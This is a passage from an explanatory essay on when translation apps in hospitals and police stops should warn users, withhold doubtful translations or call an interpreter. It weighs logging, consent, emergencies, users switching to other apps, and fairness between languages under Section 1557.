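A specific warning is more useful, but it has to reach the person who can act on it. If the doubtful text is the Vietnamese version of a doctor's instruction, the app should warn the doctor in English. If it is the patient's answer, the patient also needs to know, because they may otherwise assume the doctor has understood.

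#### Hiding the output and calling an interpreter

An app that withholds a translation needs to offer another way to communicate. It could display a message that it can't translate the sentence reliably, with a button that calls an interpreter. The interpreter could receive the conversation so far, so the patient wouldn't have to start again. The app could also suggest a fixed phrase with the same meaning.

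The app should limit how many times a user can rephrase the sentence, since some version will eventually pass by luck. It also needs an emergency override, which should record the translation for a later check.

#### Keeping a record

A translation can be checked afterwards, as HHS requires in emergencies, only if someone has kept it. The missing text from the Kansas traffic stop could not be checked. A useful log would contain the original speech, the transcript, the translation, the app version, the score, what each person saw, and who reviewed the translation and when.

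In *The Machine Translation Guardrail in Section 1557*, Dynamic Language claims that most organisations can't show from their records which translations a human reviewed, and many hospitals may be among them. The company has an interest in finding this problem because the compliance teams it writes for might become its customers. Logs of medical conversations also create a privacy risk, and Section 1557 requires language services to protect patients' privacy.

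#### What deployed products do

LingualAI is the clearest example of a medical product that gives users feedback on translation quality, though its developers have not published a test of that feedback. BabelDr is designed to withhold translations by limiting what the doctor can say, but it does not score the output. It isn't clear whether the translating body cameras that police adopted in 2026 give officers any indication of how reliable a translation is.

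No published trial appears to report how many harmful translations and how many sound ones a deployed medical or police product has withheld. Developers could calculate both numbers from stored logs if bilingual reviewers labelled a sample that included the withheld translations.

### The user cannot see the error

The simplest argument for withholding is that a warning leaves the decision to someone who can't read the translation. That can go wrong, as with the physicians who would have handed over a life-threatening instruction even though it had the lowest quality label. When people ignore warnings, that is a reason to withhold the translation, at least if the estimator is good enough.

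Defenders of apps can reply that a doctor can't check a human interpreter either, and that interpreters also make mistakes. Judging by the Seattle audit, this objection holds up well for Spanish but poorly for Somali. Apps should therefore be compared with human interpreters or translators using the error rates of those a hospital can actually get in the language it needs.

An interpreter who hears "hold your insulin" can ask whether the doctor means "skip it". A translation app could ask such questions too, and if it did so reliably, there would be less reason to withhold doubtful translations.

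### The weaker party bears the harm

The doctor or officer usually chooses the app, and the patient or suspect suffers if it is wrong. It is therefore risky to let institutions set the threshold for withholding translations based on their own costs. A hospital pays for the interpreter, but the patient bears most of the injury from a mistranslation and may never discover its cause, so a hospital that counted only its own expenses would release too many doubtful translations.

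But delay also harms patients. Section 1557 requires language services to be both "accurate and timely", and the two can conflict. The 0.1% limit on risk for a question about drug allergies assumed that the alternative was an ordinary call to an interpreter. If the patient is struggling to breathe and waiting would be 200 times as bad as waiting for that call, the limit rises to 20%, so a translation that a clinic should withhold may be worth using in an ambulance.

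#### When there is no interpreter

The objection is even stronger when waiting won't produce an interpreter, because a doubtful translation may be better than gestures or no explanation. About 28.5 million people in the United States had limited English in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), and about half of such adults report having faced a language barrier in health care.

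This reasoning already applies to people under the health rule. In an emergency, a hospital may temporarily rely on an untrained adult or a child if no qualified interpreter is immediately available, provided that an interpreter later confirms or adds to their interpretation. It would be hard to justify allowing a child to interpret but forbidding a good app under the same conditions.

Still, the availability of interpreters depends partly on choices made in advance. The trooper in the Kansas case did not know that he could reach a live interpreter. A hospital can greatly reduce the delay caused by withholding a translation if it contracts for telephone interpreting and links the app's warning to the number. If it hasn't done so, it shouldn't use that delay as an argument for the app.

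A patient may also prefer the app, for instance to avoid discussing a sexual health problem through an interpreter they don't know. The rule lets patients decline language help. But a patient can't make an informed choice without knowing how often the app is wrong in their language, and few hospitals could currently tell them.

### Consent needs exact meaning

The case for withholding is strongest when someone may give up a right without realising it. A translation can keep the topic and most of the words but still turn a request into a statement, as in the Ramirez-Mendoza stop.

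Courts have not required perfect translation, but they were ruling on conversations that had already happened. An officer deciding how to ask for consent to a search can easily use a professionally translated form instead of machine translation. If no form exists in the driver's language and nobody can interpret, the officer can choose not to ask. The police then give up a possible search, at no loss to the driver.

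Medical consent is harder because waiting can harm the patient. Section 1557 requires language help to protect the patient's "independent decision-making ability". That supports using an interpreter for planned surgery, where an hour's delay rarely matters. It does not settle what a surgeon should do when a patient is bleeding and the only translation available is from a machine translation app on a phone.

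### Users may turn to another app

A user who sees a blank screen can open a free translation app on a personal phone, which has no threshold and keeps no log. In the constructed example, the filter stopped 16 harmful translations and 98 sound ones. If half of the affected users got the same translations from another app and acted on them, eight more harmful translations would reach patients, for a total of 12. If an error is 50 times as bad as an interruption, the total loss would be 657, compared with 314 if no one bypassed the filter and 1,000 if the hospital released everything.

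In this calculation, each user who avoids the filter reduces its benefit, but the filter never does worse than having none. In practice, it could do worse if users switch to an app that makes more errors, or if they waste time before switching. The hospital would also lose the record of what the patient heard when users switch.

False alarms probably encourage this behaviour, because staff who learn that most interruptions are needless might stop taking them seriously. A hospital can ban personal apps, but making an interpreter quicker to reach than those apps is more likely to work.

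### Fairness between languages

Translation systems and quality estimators both tend to be worse for languages with little training data, so a Somali-speaking patient would have many more translations withheld than a Spanish-speaking one. Interpreters are often scarcest for those languages too.

Equal refusal rates would not be fair either. In the Seattle audit, 7% of the Spanish sections and 92% of the Somali ones had errors that could affect care. If a hospital withheld 7% of the sections in each language, it would release 93 of every 100 Somali sections, and 85 of those would contain such errors even if its estimator were perfect. The refusals in Somali mostly reflect bad translations. Releasing those translations would give Somali families the same access as Spanish-speaking families, but to much less reliable translations.

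Refusals are harder to defend when the translations are sound and the estimator gives them low scores only because it doesn't support the language. To tell poor scoring from poor translation, a hospital needs to know, for each language, what share of sound translations it withholds and what share of released translations are harmful. If it withholds many sound translations, it should recalibrate or replace the estimator. If most translations are bad, it should spend on interpreters for that language.

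How American law treats uneven refusals now depends on who enforces it. The Department of Justice (2025) ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, so a policy with unequal effects no longer violates them without discriminatory intent. HHS followed in July 2026, although it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states maintain that unjustified disparate impacts are still unlawful, particularly when less harmful options are available. Calibrating each language separately might count as such an option.

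Section 1557 requires meaningful access for each individual patient in every state. A hospital that withholds every Somali translation must still take reasonable steps to communicate with its Somali-speaking patients and must offer a qualified interpreter when they need interpretation.
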